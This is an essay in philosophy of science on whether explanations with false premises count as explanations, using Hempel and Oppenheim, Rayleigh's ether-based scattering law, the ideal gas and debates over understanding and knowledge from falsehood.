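Someone who says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea is trying to explain a real fact, unlike someone who tries to explain why Christoph Müller's tooth turned to gold, which never happened. But the premise that the sky reflects the sea is false, and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation with a false premise is a bad explanation or no explanation at all.

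### Four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, list four conditions that a sound explanation has to meet:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the explanandum would not follow without them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so that experiment or observation could test it, at least in principle.
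4. The statements in the explanans are true.

In one of their examples, somebody plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks. Then the mercury warms too, and because it expands much more than glass, the column climbs. The explanans consists of statements about the particular case (the tube is glass, it is partly full of mercury, it is now in hot water) and laws about how heat spreads and how materials expand.

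The third condition adds nothing to the first, as Hempel and Oppenheim admit. If the explanandum describes something observable, whatever entails it has at least one testable consequence. They list the condition separately because some popular explanations violate it. Some biologists, for example, explained the phenomena of life by an "entelechy", or vital force, but gave no way to test for it and no laws describing how it acted.

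The fourth condition is the controversial one. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the available evidence strongly confirm the explanans, but they rejected this because evidence can change. Suppose all the available evidence supports the premises of an explanation, and later findings tell heavily against them. On the weaker condition, the account was a correct explanation at first and then stopped being one. But people say that such an account was never correct, although there was once good reason to think it was.

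The same argument applies to laws. In the 1770s the astronomer Johann Bode put forward a formula for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In units of the Earth's distance, the formula is 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where n is 5 for Saturn and 7 for Neptune. It gives 10 for Saturn, close to the true value of about 9.5, but 38.8 for Neptune, which is only about 30 units away. We say that the formula had only looked like a law, not that it was one until astronomers discovered Neptune.

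This seems right about the word "correct", but well-supported explanations may still need a name of their own, and Hempel later gave them one. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* he distinguished true explanations, explanations that the evidence supports more or less strongly, and potential explanations, whose premises need not be true. The fourth condition also has the drawback that people can be no surer of having explained something than they are of the premises. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, reports that many authors find the condition too strong and would accept a high degree of confirmation or approximate truth instead. He names Nancy Cartwright, Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan among those who reject it.

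### Potential and actual explanations

A potential explanation is an account that would explain the fact if its premises were true. If they are true, it is an actual explanation. The story about the sea is at best a potential explanation of the blue sky.

Logicians make a similar distinction between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Whatever reflects the sea is blue; the sky reflects the sea; therefore the sky is blue" is valid but unsound, even though its conclusion is true. Hempel and Oppenheim's first condition requires validity, and their fourth adds the true premises needed for soundness.

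This is why they don't separately require the explanandum to be true. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, so if the explanandum is false ("the sky is green at noon"), at least one premise must be false too. This guarantee holds only for deductive explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes how Hempel later admitted statistical explanations, in which the premises make the explanandum highly probable without entailing it. For example, a patient with a streptococcus infection has taken penicillin, and most such patients recover. Both statements could be true even if the patient did not recover, in which case the premises would be true but the explanandum false.

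The comparison with logic does not settle whether a potential explanation is an explanation. An unsound argument is clearly still an argument, but a potential explanation may be like a potential winner, who may never win anything.

### Did Ptolemy explain anything?

From the Earth, a planet such as Mars occasionally seems to stop, move backwards against the stars for a while, and then go forwards again. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy accounted for this by saying that each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. Planets do not move on epicycles, so according to the strictest view, Ptolemy never explained their backward motion, but only thought he did. On this view, "explain" is factive, meaning that it requires truth, as "know" does.

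One objection to requiring true premises is that historians talk naturally of "Ptolemy's explanation". But this phrase may only report what Ptolemy *took* to be the explanation, just as "the detective's culprit" can refer to an innocent man. Van Fraassen, however, points out that people often say a theory explains something without implying that the theory is true, although his own theory requires a true answer to a why-question to have a true premise.

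Another option is to call Ptolemy's account an explanation and rate its correctness separately from its other merits. This fits the view of the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who treats explaining as an act by which a speaker tries to make something understandable to an audience. Ptolemy's account is incorrect, but his readers could follow it and use it to calculate where the planets would be. Conversely, the statement "the fire broke out because of the event on page 17" cites the true cause but doesn't help anyone understand why the fire broke out.

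The philosopher Marc Lange (2008) thinks that people use the word "explanation" both for accounts that must be true and for accounts that may be false. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked him about a murder and a butler with a nasty character and a grudge against the victim. The claim that the butler did it with an axe seems very explanatory even if he is innocent, yet in that case nobody seems to have explained the murder. Lange replies that "Jones died because the butler killed him with an ax" is false if the butler did not kill Jones, because an event has to happen to cause anything.

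On the other hand, scientists comparing two incompatible theories may say that theory A explains one fact, that theory B explains that fact and another, and that B is therefore more plausible. At least one of the theories must be false, but the scientists say that both explain something. Lange notes that they could instead say that *if* A is true, it explains the first fact, and *if* B is true, it explains both. He thinks this rephrasing is less convincing for theories that use frictionless planes and other idealizations, since people say these theories explain things even though they know the theories are strictly false.

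Idealizations aside, the rephrasing makes the second use of "explains" a claim about potential explanations. This suggests the disagreement over Ptolemy is largely verbal. Both sides can agree that his premises were false but would have accounted for the backward motion if true. Scientists need this weaker sense of "explains" whenever they compare theories before knowing which is true (whether they should believe the theory that explains best is a further question). The stronger sense matters in the butler case because a detective with only a potential explanation may arrest the wrong man.

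### What people call an explanation

If the dispute is partly about a word, it makes sense to find out how people use it. For *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues recruited 297 people online and gave each three short stories about a scientific account of the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts. In one story, a little-known scientist called Dr Nikro works out how colour experiences arise in the brain and posts his calculations on his website.

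The researchers varied what the stories said about the account. In some versions it was accurate, in others it might be accurate, and in others it had seemed possible but turned out to be false. There were also versions in which nobody could ever understand it. Participants rated how far they agreed that the account was an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). After the researchers removed repeat participants and people who failed the comprehension questions, 683 ratings remained. The table gives the average ratings, with those from people who had taken at least five college science courses in the last column.

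| What the story said about the account | Fewer than five science courses | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Possibly accurate | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Seemed possible, but turned out false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Text too complex for anyone to understand | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Text about properties too exotic for anyone to understand | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| Simulation too complex for anyone to understand | −0.61 | −0.37 |

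People with less scientific training rated an account that turned out to be false clearly lower than an accurate one. Among those with more training, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Braverman and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that practising scientists do not require an explanation to be accurate.

The evidence is very tentative. The comparison in the more highly trained group involves only 26 ratings of accurate accounts and 22 of false ones. The drop between them is 0.68 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.4 to 1.8, calculated from the published standard deviations. That range includes both no drop and the 1.43-point drop in the other group. Also, someone who has taken five college courses is not necessarily a scientist. Both groups' ratings of the false accounts are perhaps more informative. They averaged close to zero, meaning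 neither agreement nor disagreement, which is roughly what one would expect if the word has two uses and the question does not indicate which one is meant.

An overlapping group did test professional scientists, but on whether an explanation has to be understandable. In *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014) argued against philosophers who count a vast computer simulation as an explanation even if no human can understand it. Participants read about a scientific model, for instance of gamma-ray bursts. In the first version the model had made its subject intelligible to someone, in the second it could do so but had not, and in the third it never could. In one experiment with lay participants, 85 percent of those who read the first version said the model was simple enough for other scientists to understand the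 bursts, compared with 58 percent of those who read the second. Of those who read the third, 82 percent said the model was too complex.

Professional scientists were less likely to remember the model as an explanation in the second and third versions than in the first. Waskan and colleagues conclude that both lay people and scientists require an explanation to *actually* make something intelligible, not just be able to. A false account can meet that requirement if "intelligible" means only that somebody sees how the thing could have come about. We can't learn from a survey of usage whether people ought to be satisfied with that.

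### True premises that explain nothing

Even if an explanation needs true premises, they are not sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a flagpole and its shadow. Light travels in straight lines, so when the Sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground:

s = h / tan θ

With the Sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long, and the pole's height helps to explain that length. But we can also derive the height from the shadow, since h = s × tan θ. The premises are again true and include the same law, and the conclusion follows from them. This derivation meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the length of the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

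Another well-known example concerns a barometer. Suppose that a storm follows every sharp fall in its reading. This law and a sharp fall this morning entail that there will be a storm, but the fall in the reading doesn't explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm.

In the third example, a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with her wand, and the salt then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the argument meets the formal conditions, but ordinary salt dissolves too. Similarly, no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, yet the pills do not explain why John Jones, who takes them, is not pregnant.

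"All hexed salt dissolves in water" has no exceptions, and it correctly predicts that salt no witch has touched yet would dissolve if it were hexed and put in water. A defender of Hempel might still deny that it is a law. But Hempel never found a definition of a law that satisfied him, so the defender would find it hard to exclude this one on principle.

Probabilities help with two of the examples. The air pressure screens off the barometer's reading from the storm, as Janet's choice of department screened off her sex from her rejection. Likewise, once we know that a sample is salt, the hex makes no further difference to whether it will dissolve. But this test does not rule out the flagpole argument, because the pole's height and the shadow are equally good evidence about each other. The causal conception of explanation supplies the missing direction, from the pole to the shadow.

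Hempel and Oppenheim also worked out a formal definition of explanation, and Salmon describes an example that shows how easily true premises can be irrelevant. The fact to be explained is that Mount Everest is snow-capped. One premise is the law that all metals conduct heat well. The other is that Mount Everest is snow-capped if the statement "if the Eiffel Tower is metal, it conducts heat well" is true.

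1. The law implies that the Eiffel Tower conducts heat well if it is metal.
2. The odd premise says that, if this is so, Mount Everest is snow-capped.
3. So Mount Everest is snow-capped.

The odd premise is true, because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its second part is. The derivation also needs the law. But the conductivity of metals has nothing to do with the snow, and our only reason to accept the odd premise is that we already know the snow is there. Hempel and Oppenheim saw the problem and required some way to verify such a premise without thereby verifying the explanandum. In 1961 Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague found other irrelevant derivations that met this requirement, and Kaplan and Jaegwon Kim then blocked those. These repairs deal with tricks of logic, so they do not help with the flagpole example.

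### Knowledge from a miscount

Philosophers have a similar dispute about knowledge. Nobody can know a falsehood, but perhaps someone can come to know a truth by inferring it from one. Gilbert Harman denied this in a principle quoted at the start of *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood* (Ball and Blome-Tillmann, 2014): "Reasoning that essentially involves false conclusions, intermediate or final, cannot give one knowledge."

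Suppose a teacher has good evidence that her student Nogot owns a Ford, and infers that somebody in the class owns one. Nogot does not, but unknown to the teacher, another student, Havit, does. Her conclusion is true by luck, and most philosophers agree that she does not know it. This is called a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who published influential examples in 1963. The word "essentially" in Harman's principle matters because if the teacher also had good evidence about Havit's Ford, she would know that somebody owns one despite her mistake about Nogot.

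Ted Warfield argued that a person can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. In his best-known example, he counts the people at his talk, gets 53, and infers that his 100 handouts are enough. Only 52 people are there, because he counted someone twice who had changed seats. His premise is false, but surely he still knows that he has enough handouts.

Ball and Blome-Tillmann agree that he knows it, but deny that he knows it *from* the false premise. In their view, he also believes, perhaps without noticing, that there are about 53 people in the room, and his conclusion rests on this true belief. As a test, they imagine that someone who has counted the audience fifteen times tells him that the number is certainly not 53. He would stop believing that there are exactly 53 people but would not start to worry about the handouts.

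They contrast this with a man who wants to know whether to take his winter coat to Toronto, where the average low in March is −5 degrees Celsius. He converts this to Fahrenheit with the wrong formula, makes several typing errors on his calculator, gets 18 degrees and decides to take the coat. (The correct figure is 23, not the 15 they give, but the error does not affect their argument.) Without the typing errors, he would have got about 49 degrees and left the coat at home. He is right to take it, but he does not know that he will need it, because his decision depended on the false number.

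Schnee, in *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood*, starts from a similar case. Ellie's favourite programme runs from six to seven. Her watch shows six thirty, so she infers that the programme is on, but the watch is two minutes slow. If she also believes that it is *about* six thirty, that true belief can support her knowledge. A defender of knowledge from falsehood therefore has to suppose that she lacks this belief, and Schnee asks why Ellie might form only exact beliefs about the time. One good reason would be that she knows her watch is usually out by an hour or more when it is wrong. But then it is pure luck that the watch is only two minutes out this evening, and she does not know that her programme is on. So either Ellie's knowledge does not depend on the false premise, or she does not have the knowledge.

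Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, also reject Warfield's conclusion, but they doubt that people hold the approximate beliefs that Ball and Blome-Tillmann attribute to them. On their account, the speaker knows that his count came to 53 and that a count like this may be off by about five either way. He can therefore infer that there are fewer than 100 people without assuming that there are exactly 53, or even about 53. They add that anyone who defends knowledge from falsehood has to explain how Warfield's speaker differs from the teacher in the Gettier case, who also relied on a false premise.

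Hofmann and Kohl's challenge is fair, but their own account is open to the doubt they raise about approximate beliefs. A person who counts heads before a talk may never think about margins of error. Hofmann and Kohl say that someone who does not know the margin does not know the conclusion, which seems too strict when the speaker has nearly twice as many handouts as he needs. The fifteen counts are good evidence that his confidence does not depend on the exact number, but it is much harder to tell which true belief it does depend on.

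### What depends on the explanation

Hofmann and Kohl also discuss Peter Klein's example of Virginia, whose parents tell her that Santa Claus will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve. She infers that there will be presents there on Christmas morning. Before Christmas, her belief about Santa is part of her reason for expecting presents, and philosophers can argue about whether she knows that they are coming. On Christmas morning she can see the presents, so she now uses Santa only to explain why they are there. Her explanation is false, but she knows just as well as her parents do that the presents are there.

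As with the presents on Christmas morning, someone who believes that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea already knew from looking that it was blue, so her knowledge never depended on the explanation. If she learns that the explanation is false, she has to give up her claim to understand why the sky is blue, but she has no reason to doubt that it is. In Warfield's example, by contrast, the premise was supposed to support the conclusion, so its falsity threatened what the speaker knew.

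However, a person who finds out that her explanation is false should also doubt the fact if the explanation was her only remaining reason to believe it. This may have been the case for participants in the firefighter experiment once they knew that the case studies were fictitious.

The same argument can also be used both to explain and to predict. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have been used to predict the event beforehand. Someone who thinks the sky is blue because it reflects the sea can therefore use that explanation to predict the color of skies she has never seen. If she thinks that only a sea can make a sky blue, she will wrongly infer that no part of the Martian sky is ever blue, when in fact the sky near the sun is blue at sunset on Mars.

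## How can a false premise do explanatory work?

Physicists still use the fourth-power law of scattering to explain the blue sky, but its original derivation, like the story about the sea, started from a false premise. When Lord Rayleigh derived the law in 1871, he treated light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that physicists thought filled all space. The ether does not exist, so either a false premise can help explain something, or Rayleigh's argument succeeded without this one.

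### From fine particles to air

In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists could not explain the colour or polarization of skylight. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and in polarized light all the vibrations lie along a single line. As Young recounts in *Rayleigh scattering*, François Arago discovered in 1809 that skylight is strongly polarized at 90 degrees from the Sun.

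Most explanations of the sky's blue relied on reflection. Isaac Newton thought that condensing vapours produced it by the same process that colours a thin film. Rudolf Clausius thought that the light came from tiny water bubbles. He needed bubbles because enough full drops to light up the sky would also have blurred every star into a disc. But light reflected from water is most strongly polarized at about 76 degrees from the Sun. The astronomer John Herschel worked out that the 90 degrees observed in the sky would require the light to reflect "in air upon air", but a surface with air on both sides reflects nothing.

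In 1868 John Tyndall noticed a sky-blue colour in clouds of very fine particles he was making in his laboratory. The light they scattered at right angles to the beam was polarized, whatever the particles were made of. He concluded that similar particles make the sky blue. He also insisted, wrongly, that a clean gas scatters no light.

Rayleigh, in *Scientific Papers*, blamed the difficulty about polarization on the word "reflection". The laws of reflection apply only to surfaces much larger than a wavelength, and Tyndall's particles had to be smaller than that to produce the colour. Rayleigh supposed instead that a particle weighs down the ether around it and so disturbs the passing wave. In principle, pushing the ether there back and forth along the wave's line of vibration would cancel the disturbance, so the scattered light must be what the opposite pushes would produce. Such pushes cannot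 send a transverse wave along their own line. So if sunlight comes straight down, an observer to the north or south of the particle receives only the east–west part of the vibration, which is completely polarized light.

For the colour, Rayleigh wanted to know how the ratio *i* of the scattered wave's amplitude to the incoming wave's amplitude depends on the wavelength λ. He listed everything else that could affect it, namely the particle's volume *v*, the observer's distance *r*, the speed of light, and the density of the ether inside and outside the particle. He then argued from the units alone:

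1. The ratio *i* is a pure number, so all the units on the other side must cancel.
2. Only the densities involve mass, so they can enter only as the ratio of one to the other, which is also a pure number.
3. Of the quantities that remain, only the speed of light involves time, so it cannot enter at all.
4. The amplitude is proportional to *v* and to 1/*r*. Since *v* is a length cubed and *r* is a length, the units cancel only if *i* is also proportional to 1/λ².

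This gives

*i* ∝ *v* / (*r*λ²)

The intensity of light goes as the square of the amplitude, hence as 1/λ⁴.

Rayleigh compared the sky with sunlight that had passed through white paper, at four points in the spectrum from red to blue. With the sky's relative brightness set to 25 at the first point, his law predicted 40, 63 and 80 at the others, and he observed 41, 71 and 90. The thin film of a bubble reflects in proportion to 1/λ², which would have given only about 45 at the last point. He warned against putting much weight on these figures, partly because the paper may have been slightly yellow, but they clearly fit his law better than the bubble explanation.

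In 1881 he replaced the other premises, deriving the results again from James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, in which light is a disturbance of electric and magnetic fields. By then he thought the elastic-solid theory was inconsistent. To explain how crystals split a ray of light in two, the solid's rigidity had to vary with direction inside a crystal, but to explain reflection, it had to be the same in every material.

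In 1899 he returned to the subject in *On the Transmission of Light through an Atmosphere containing Small Particles*, and this time the scatterers were the molecules of the air itself. Maxwell had written to him in 1873 hoping to learn something about the size of these molecules. Young gives the resulting formula for *h*, the rate at which a beam loses light as it crosses a gas:

*h* = 32π³(μ − 1)² / (3*n*λ⁴)

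Here μ is the refractive index, which measures how strongly the gas bends light, and *n* is the number of molecules per unit volume. Rayleigh also used the formula in reverse, to calculate from the dimming of starlight that a cubic centimetre of air contains at least 7 × 10¹⁸ molecules. The modern figure is about 2.7 × 10¹⁹.

### Which of the false premises mattered?

The false premise of an ether did not make the law wrong, because none of the four steps in the dimensional argument requires the vibrating medium to be a solid. The densities enter only as a ratio. The steps do require that the particles be much smaller than the wavelength and that the scattered amplitude be proportional to their volume, and both conditions also hold in the electromagnetic theory.

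The ether assumption did affect the predicted polarization. In the elastic-solid theory, a small particle's scattering depends only on its volume, so light scattered at right angles must be completely polarized whatever the particle's shape. In the electromagnetic theory, scattering also depends on shape. Rayleigh suggested in 1899 that elongated molecules might help explain why skylight is incompletely polarized at 90 degrees. His son later found incomplete polarization in light scattered by carefully filtered gases, though impurities spoiled some of his early measurements.

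Rayleigh's 1871 account also relied on foreign particles in the air. He thought they might be common salt, but said the optical evidence gave no clue to their composition. Replacing salt with another substance, or even with air molecules, does not change the fourth power. But the difference between foreign particles and air molecules does matter for predicting how the sky would look if the air were perfectly clean. Tyndall said it would be black, while Rayleigh later concluded, correctly, that it would still be blue.

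Rayleigh also introduced a smaller falsehood by ignoring the fact that materials bend short waves slightly more than long ones. According to Young, the effective power for air is about 4.08 rather than 4. This correction raises the ratio of blue to red scattering only from about 4.4 to about 4.5.

So whether a false premise matters depends on the fact it is used to explain. The premise of an elastic solid is harmless in an explanation of the colour but not in one of the incomplete polarization.

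By 1899 the elastic solid had also become an idealization, a falsehood deliberately introduced into a theory or model for a purpose. In 1871 Rayleigh had left open whether light really is a motion in a medium like an ordinary solid or only obeys similar equations. In 1899 he again developed the theory from the elastic solid to make comparison with his earlier papers easier, although he preferred the electric theory "on every ground except that of easy intelligibility".

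### A gas that cannot exist

The standard example of an idealization is the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. One mole of it (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) at absolute temperature *T* in a volume *V* has the pressure

*P* = *RT* / *V*

where *R* is a constant. Johannes van der Waals corrected both falsehoods in 1873:

*P* = *RT* / (*V* − *b*) − *a* / *V*²

The constant *b* accounts for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and the term with *a* accounts for their attraction, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.59 (with volumes in litres and pressures in atmospheres) and *b* is about 0.0427. The table gives the pressure of one mole at 0 °C.

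| Volume | Ideal gas | Van der Waals | Ideal value too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 litres | 1.001 atm | 0.995 atm | about 0.5 percent |
| 0.5 litres | 44.8 atm | 34.6 atm | about 30 percent |

The premises are equally false in both rows, since the molecules are the same size and attract each other in the same way. But in the small container they are much closer together. There, the space they take up adds about 4 atmospheres and their attraction removes about 14. An engineer who used the ideal law for the small container would be badly wrong, and would also miss the fact that carbon dioxide in this state is close to turning liquid, which an ideal gas never does. (The van der Waals equation is itself only approximate, but it is much closer to the truth here.)

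### Falsehoods that help

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks an idealization shows which factors people can ignore. Like Lipton, he looks for the causes that make a difference. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross, 2021) gives the example of a real gas, whose molecules collide with one another. For Strevens, these collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law (pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature). A model without collisions correctly indicates that they are irrelevant, and Strevens even considers it a better explanation than a model that describes them accurately.

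This fits the two containers well. In the 22.4-litre container, the pressure is about one atmosphere whether or not the molecules attract each other, so an explanation of that fact may leave attraction out. Attraction does make a difference to the more precise fact that the pressure is 0.995 atmospheres. In the half-litre container, a model that leaves attraction out wrongly implies that it is irrelevant.

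The case is harder if we heat the half-litre container to about 665 °C. According to the van der Waals equation, the molecules' size now raises the pressure by about 14 atmospheres and their attraction lowers it by the same amount, so the ideal law gives the right answer, 154 atmospheres. But each factor is still relevant, because correcting only one of the falsehoods would make the answer worse. Strevens could correctly reply that the two factors together make no difference to the pressure, but somebody who learned only that the ideal law works here would not learn that two large effects cancel.

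Catherine Elgin gives falsehoods a more central role. She calls some of them "felicitous" because they draw attention to a feature that the real thing shares. A paint sample, for example, has a colour and also stands for it. Similarly, an ideal gas displays a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that real gases show at low enough density. Elgin points out that the ideal gas law is central to thermodynamics and that scientists do not aim to replace it with something more accurate. She concludes that the claims at the core of our understanding can be only "true enough" for the purpose.

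Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations help people see causal patterns, which are regular ways in which some things depend on others. Real events are complicated and contain many such patterns at once, and which one a scientist needs to see depends on what she is investigating. Unlike Strevens, Potochnik allows an idealization to ignore something that makes a large difference in the case at hand. The ideal law predicts that compressing the cold carbon dioxide from one litre to half a litre doubles its pressure, but van der Waals's equation predicts an increase by a factor of only about 1.75. The pattern is still recognizable, though the ideal law gets the pressure itself badly wrong. The idealization seems reasonable for someone who wants to understand gases in general, but much less so for someone choosing the thickness of a tank.

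These three accounts connect the falsehood to something true, whether an irrelevance, a shared feature or a pattern. De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, require a theory to be effective rather than true. Roughly, a theory gives understanding if scientists who use it tend to get correct predictions, practical applications or fruitful ideas for further research.

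One example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. In their view, a candle under a jar goes out because the enclosed air can hold only so much phlogiston. They also explained why heating certain ores with charcoal produces metal. Charcoal burns almost completely, so they took it to be rich in phlogiston, which they thought it passed on to the ore. The theory also grouped burning, rusting and breathing together, as modern chemistry does. But Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning substances take up oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist.

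Opinions of the phlogiston theory vary widely. *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* quotes a writer of 1930 who thought that phlogiston "nearly destroyed the progress of chemistry". According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher believes that Lavoisier's evidence defeated the theory, but grants that at first neither it nor Lavoisier's theory clearly fitted the observations better. Kitcher thinks the phlogiston theory failed because it could not deal with new evidence from the 1780s.

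This history is a problem for using effectiveness as the standard for understanding. If phlogiston theory was effective in 1770 but no longer effective by 1790, a chemist whose beliefs never changed would have understood combustion and then stopped understanding it. Hempel and Oppenheim required true premises to avoid this kind of result. A defender can reply that understanding, unlike correctness, is an achievement relative to its time. But then it is no longer clear that Lavoisier's opponents and modern chemists have the same thing when both "understand" combustion.

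### Recovering truths from falsehoods

Ross defends the strictly factive view that a person's understanding consists entirely of true beliefs. He contrasts it with quasi-factivism, which allows false beliefs if they are peripheral or if most of the person's beliefs on the subject are true. To defend the strict view, he has to answer two of Elgin's arguments, one from idealizations and the other from progress. The argument from progress is that an eight-year-old who comes to believe that humans descended from apes improves her understanding of evolution, even though the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was not, strictly speaking, an ape.

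Ross replies that people can learn truths from a falsehood. Suppose a stranger from Espoo, a city next to Helsinki, tells a barman in London that he is from Helsinki. The barman now correctly believes that the stranger is Finnish and used to cold winters. If the barman has never heard of Espoo, the true answer would have taught him less. Similarly, the child learns that humans have non-human ancestors, that humans and apes have a lot in common, and that gradual change made humans what they are. Ross holds that the child's understanding consists of these beliefs, and that the sentence about apes only helped her acquire them.

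He supports this with two comparisons. In the first, two children both hold the false belief that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who thinks it was gradual understands evolution better. In the second, two children already have all the relevant true beliefs, and one then hears that humans descended from apes. If she infers nothing further that is true, her understanding doesn't improve. So understanding increases only as true beliefs are added.

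The same reply applies to idealizations. The crows on Mandarte Island in British Columbia open whelks, a kind of shellfish, by dropping them onto rocks from a height of about 5 metres. A biologist's model shows that this height strikes a good balance between the energy the crows use in flying and the chance that the shell will break. The model falsely treats all flight as horizontal, though climbing takes more energy. Ross thinks that a reader who did not notice this simplification would misunderstand the model but still understand why the crows choose that height.

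The second comparison is convincing about what the falsehood contributes once the truths are in place. Ross can also grant that the child would never have reached those truths without it, since he distinguishes what causes someone to understand from what her understanding consists of. His list of truths is less convincing. He rejects "approximately true" as a general defence of idealizations, partly because nobody has said precisely what it means and partly because it seems odd to call a finite population approximately infinite. But he describes the truths on his own list as true "at least as generalisations or approximations". For the ideal gas, we can replace the vague claim with one that is simply true, such as that one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres has a pressure within 1 percent of the ideal value. It isn't obvious that people who use other idealizations can always state,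 or even have in mind, an equally exact replacement.

Khalifa's position leaves more room for falsehoods, although Ross counts him as sympathetic to the strict view. Khalifa distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, which means relying on it for some purpose. A chemist who uses the ideal gas law accepts that molecules have no size but does not believe it, so she has no false belief. This distinction does not help with chemists who believed in phlogiston. In connection with Khalifa's discussion, Ross refers to two other ways to describe what they had. It may have been practical understanding, such as knowing how to carry out certain experiments, or a "proto-understanding" that came before genuine understanding. A chemist who could reliably turn ore into metal certainly had practical understanding. "Proto-understanding" may be little more than a new name for what de Regt and Gijsbers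 call understanding, but it has the advantage of indicating that the chemist was wrong about what happens when something burns.

### Right answers from a wrong picture

If a model gives correct answers, we may think it must represent something about the world correctly. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski develop this idea into a theory, in which a model represents a thing accurately to the extent that people can use it to draw correct inferences about that thing. If these include correct answers to questions about what would have happened under other conditions, the model also explains.

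Verreault-Julien (2021), in *Factive inferentialism and the puzzle of model-based explanation*, argues that correct inferences do not guarantee so much. A pendulum of length ℓ has a period (the time it takes to swing there and back) of

*T* = 2π√(ℓ/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long has a period of about 2 seconds. We can also rearrange the formula and correctly conclude that a pendulum with a period of 4 seconds would be about 4 metres long. But a pendulum's period doesn't explain its length, just as the shadow does not explain the height of the flagpole. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can exclude such cases by adding that only some what-if questions count, for instance those about what would change if somebody intervened. Verreault-Julien accepts this but notes that a theory of explanation is now doing the work that correct inference was supposed to do.

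His more important example is Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron moves round the nucleus in one of several fixed orbits. According to modern quantum mechanics, there are no such orbits. But physicists can use the model to work out which colours of light hydrogen gives off and to answer what-if questions about them. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich concludes that the model explains these colours even though the orbits are fictional. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would have to say that the model represents the atom accurately, at least in part. Verreault-Julien shows that people can agree on every correct inference and still disagree about whether the model represents the atom accurately and whether its explanation is true. He does not claim to refute Kuorikoski and Ylikoski.

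He offers two ways forward. One is to separate understanding from true explanation, so that a person can understand something by answering what-if questions correctly even if her model doesn't truly explain it. The other is to state which features of the model a user should attribute to the world, and in what form. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen call this rule a key, as on a map, where a red line may stand for a main road although the road isn't red. With a key for Bohr's model, a user would attribute to the world the way the colours depend on other things, but not the orbits.

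Rayleigh himself supplied something like a key. In a second paper of 1871, he wrote that "density" and "rigidity" need not be taken literally and that he was using them in a generalized sense. In his electromagnetic version ten years later, a material's response to electric forces took roughly the place of the ether's density.

### The ether and the sea

The table shows what we infer from each view about the two false premises about the sky. The entries on the ether concern only its role in explaining the sky's colour.

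| View | The elastic ether | The reflecting sea |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | Harmless, because solidity makes no difference to the fourth power | Fails, because the false premise is the supposed difference-maker |
| Elgin | Felicitous, because its waves share the relevant features of light | Not true enough |
| Potochnik | Reveals how scattering depends on wavelength | Describes a pattern that does not exist |
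| De Regt and Gijsbers | Gives understanding, because it is effective | Gives none, because it is not |
| Ross | Helps people to reach truths, but is no part of their understanding | Gives at most the little understanding that comes with any truths it leads to |
| Khalifa | Unproblematic for someone who only accepts it | Proto-understanding at most |
| Verreault-Julien | Gives correct answers, which do not show that there is an ether | Gives wrong answers |

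All these views rank the ether explanation far above the sea explanation, for related reasons. Rayleigh's argument still has small scatterers, transverse waves and the fourth-power law if we remove the solid ether, but almost nothing is left of the other explanation if we remove the sea. The ether also led to correct predictions about the spectrum, while the sea explanation wrongly implies that the sky should lose its colour far inland.

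The views disagree about a physicist who believed literally in the elastic solid. De Regt and Gijsbers can say that she understood the blue sky through her theory, including the ether. Ross would say that she understood it equally well, but only through her true beliefs about scattering. Khalifa could not defend her by saying that she merely accepted the ether, though he could defend Rayleigh this way, because Rayleigh had not committed himself. Strevens's account does not quite fit her either, because she did not put the solid into her theory to show that it was irrelevant. It fits Rayleigh's use of the solid in 1899 much better.

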